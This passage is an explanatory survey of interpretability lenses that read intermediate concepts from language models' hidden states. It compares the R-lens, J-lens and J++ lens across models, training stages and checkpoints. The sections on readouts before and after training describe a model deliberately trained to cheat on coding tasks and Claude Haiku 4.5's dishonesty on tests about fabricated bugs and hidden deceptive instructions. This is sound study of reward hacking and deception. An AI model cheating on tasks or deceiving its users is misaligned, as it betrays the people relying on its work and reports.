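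The developers tested it on five kinds of prompt with known intermediates, scoring the share of layers and prompts where the intermediate was in the top ten. It had no advantage on the smallest models. On the others it scored higher than the J-lens, and the gap was largest on the biggest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Some individual readouts differ strikingly:

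| Token read | Concept | First layer, R-lens | First layer, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | against | 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | Italy | About 5 | Never in the top 1,000 |

The developers also removed the bridge's direction from the hidden states on 30 two-hop questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This was also true when they changed only the first half of the layers, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. The early readouts therefore seem to reflect something the model uses later.

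These early readouts don't necessarily show the first hop of a query. "Italy" appears at "Verona" because the model associates the two, regardless of the rest of the prompt, and "Japan" may appear at "sushi" for the same reason. To answer a two-hop query, the model must select the right association, and a readout at layer 2 is unlikely to show that it has done so.

The DeepSeek result also needs some caution. For this model and one other, the developers tried several versions of the backward pass and kept the one that gave the best readings, but they had no such choice with the J-lens. That selection may explain part of the largest gap.

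### The J++ lens

Averaging also adds noise to the J-lens, because it gives every source position in its text equal weight, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups the hidden states at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that appear for no apparent reason. The result is still one matrix per layer.

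Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new lens shows intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their tests, though they present the work as preliminary. Because the new lens combines several changes, its overall score doesn't show how much the clustering contributes. Filtering raises the rank of every word that remains, so a fair comparison would apply the same filter to all three lenses. Learning the weights also brings back some of the fitting that the J-lens avoided, although a lens with a few learned weights has far less room to predict the answer by itself than one with a full learned matrix.

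### Readouts before and after further training

Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, the version before the training that turns it into an assistant. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that sentence, Claude's readout contained "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model's readout contained "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

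Sets of seven to ten prompts each, about bereavement, hazards and withheld answers, showed the same difference. The relevant concepts appeared in both models' readouts while they wrote a reply, but in the assistant they tended to appear earlier, while it was reading the user's message. The base model also had readable intermediate concepts that affected its answers, so later training did not create them. The researchers don't know how early in pretraining they appear.

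They also followed a model through four stages of training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. They counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readouts at the start of its replies to 40 ordinary coding requests.

| Stage | Words about deception in the readout |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | Almost none |
| After training on documents that describe cheating | Many |
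| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

The second stage is ambiguous because the model had just trained on many documents about cheating. Words about cheating could rank high because the topic was familiar, even before the model had any tendency to cheat. Nanda raises a similar worry about another deliberately altered model in the paper, since narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time.

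In a further experiment, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical reasoning. They never asked for reflection in the later tests. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in its readouts, and its average dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. To test whether the change in the readouts caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words. The score rose to 0.22, while the model without this training stayed at 0.25, so the change in the readouts seems to explain most of the change in behavior on this test. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive, removing similar directions undid only part of the improvement.

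### Comparing lenses across pretraining

Little work has used the J-lens to study readouts across pretraining. *LensLapse ONNX checkpoints* lets anyone view plain logit-lens readouts in a browser for 20 checkpoints each of three small Pythia models. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an informal data release, covers 24 checkpoints of an open 7-billion-parameter model. It tracks how the lens itself changes by applying each checkpoint's layer-20 Jacobian to the same 32 random directions, but it doesn't follow particular words.

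Its main lesson is to subtract the identity matrix from each Jacobian before comparing two lenses. Residual connections copy every state forward, so each Jacobian contains the identity matrix plus whatever the layers add, and the shared identity makes unrelated lenses look alike. For example, if one model adds (0, 1, 0) to the direction (1, 0, 0) and another adds (0, 0, 1), the results have a cosine of 0.5, although the additions have nothing in common. The lenses of an untrained network and the fully trained one had an average cosine similarity of 0.509 before the subtraction and 0.008 after it. With the identity removed, the checkpoints' lenses grew steadily more similar to the final model's during training.

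A lens fitted to the final model would therefore be a poor guide to early checkpoints, and a study of when bridge entities become readable should fit a new lens to each checkpoint. Small differences between these lenses will still mean little, since two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint on different sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of only 0.987. Fitting mistakes can also be hard to notice. Reading the state before a layer instead of after it still gave a lens with a similarity of 0.96 to a correct, published one.
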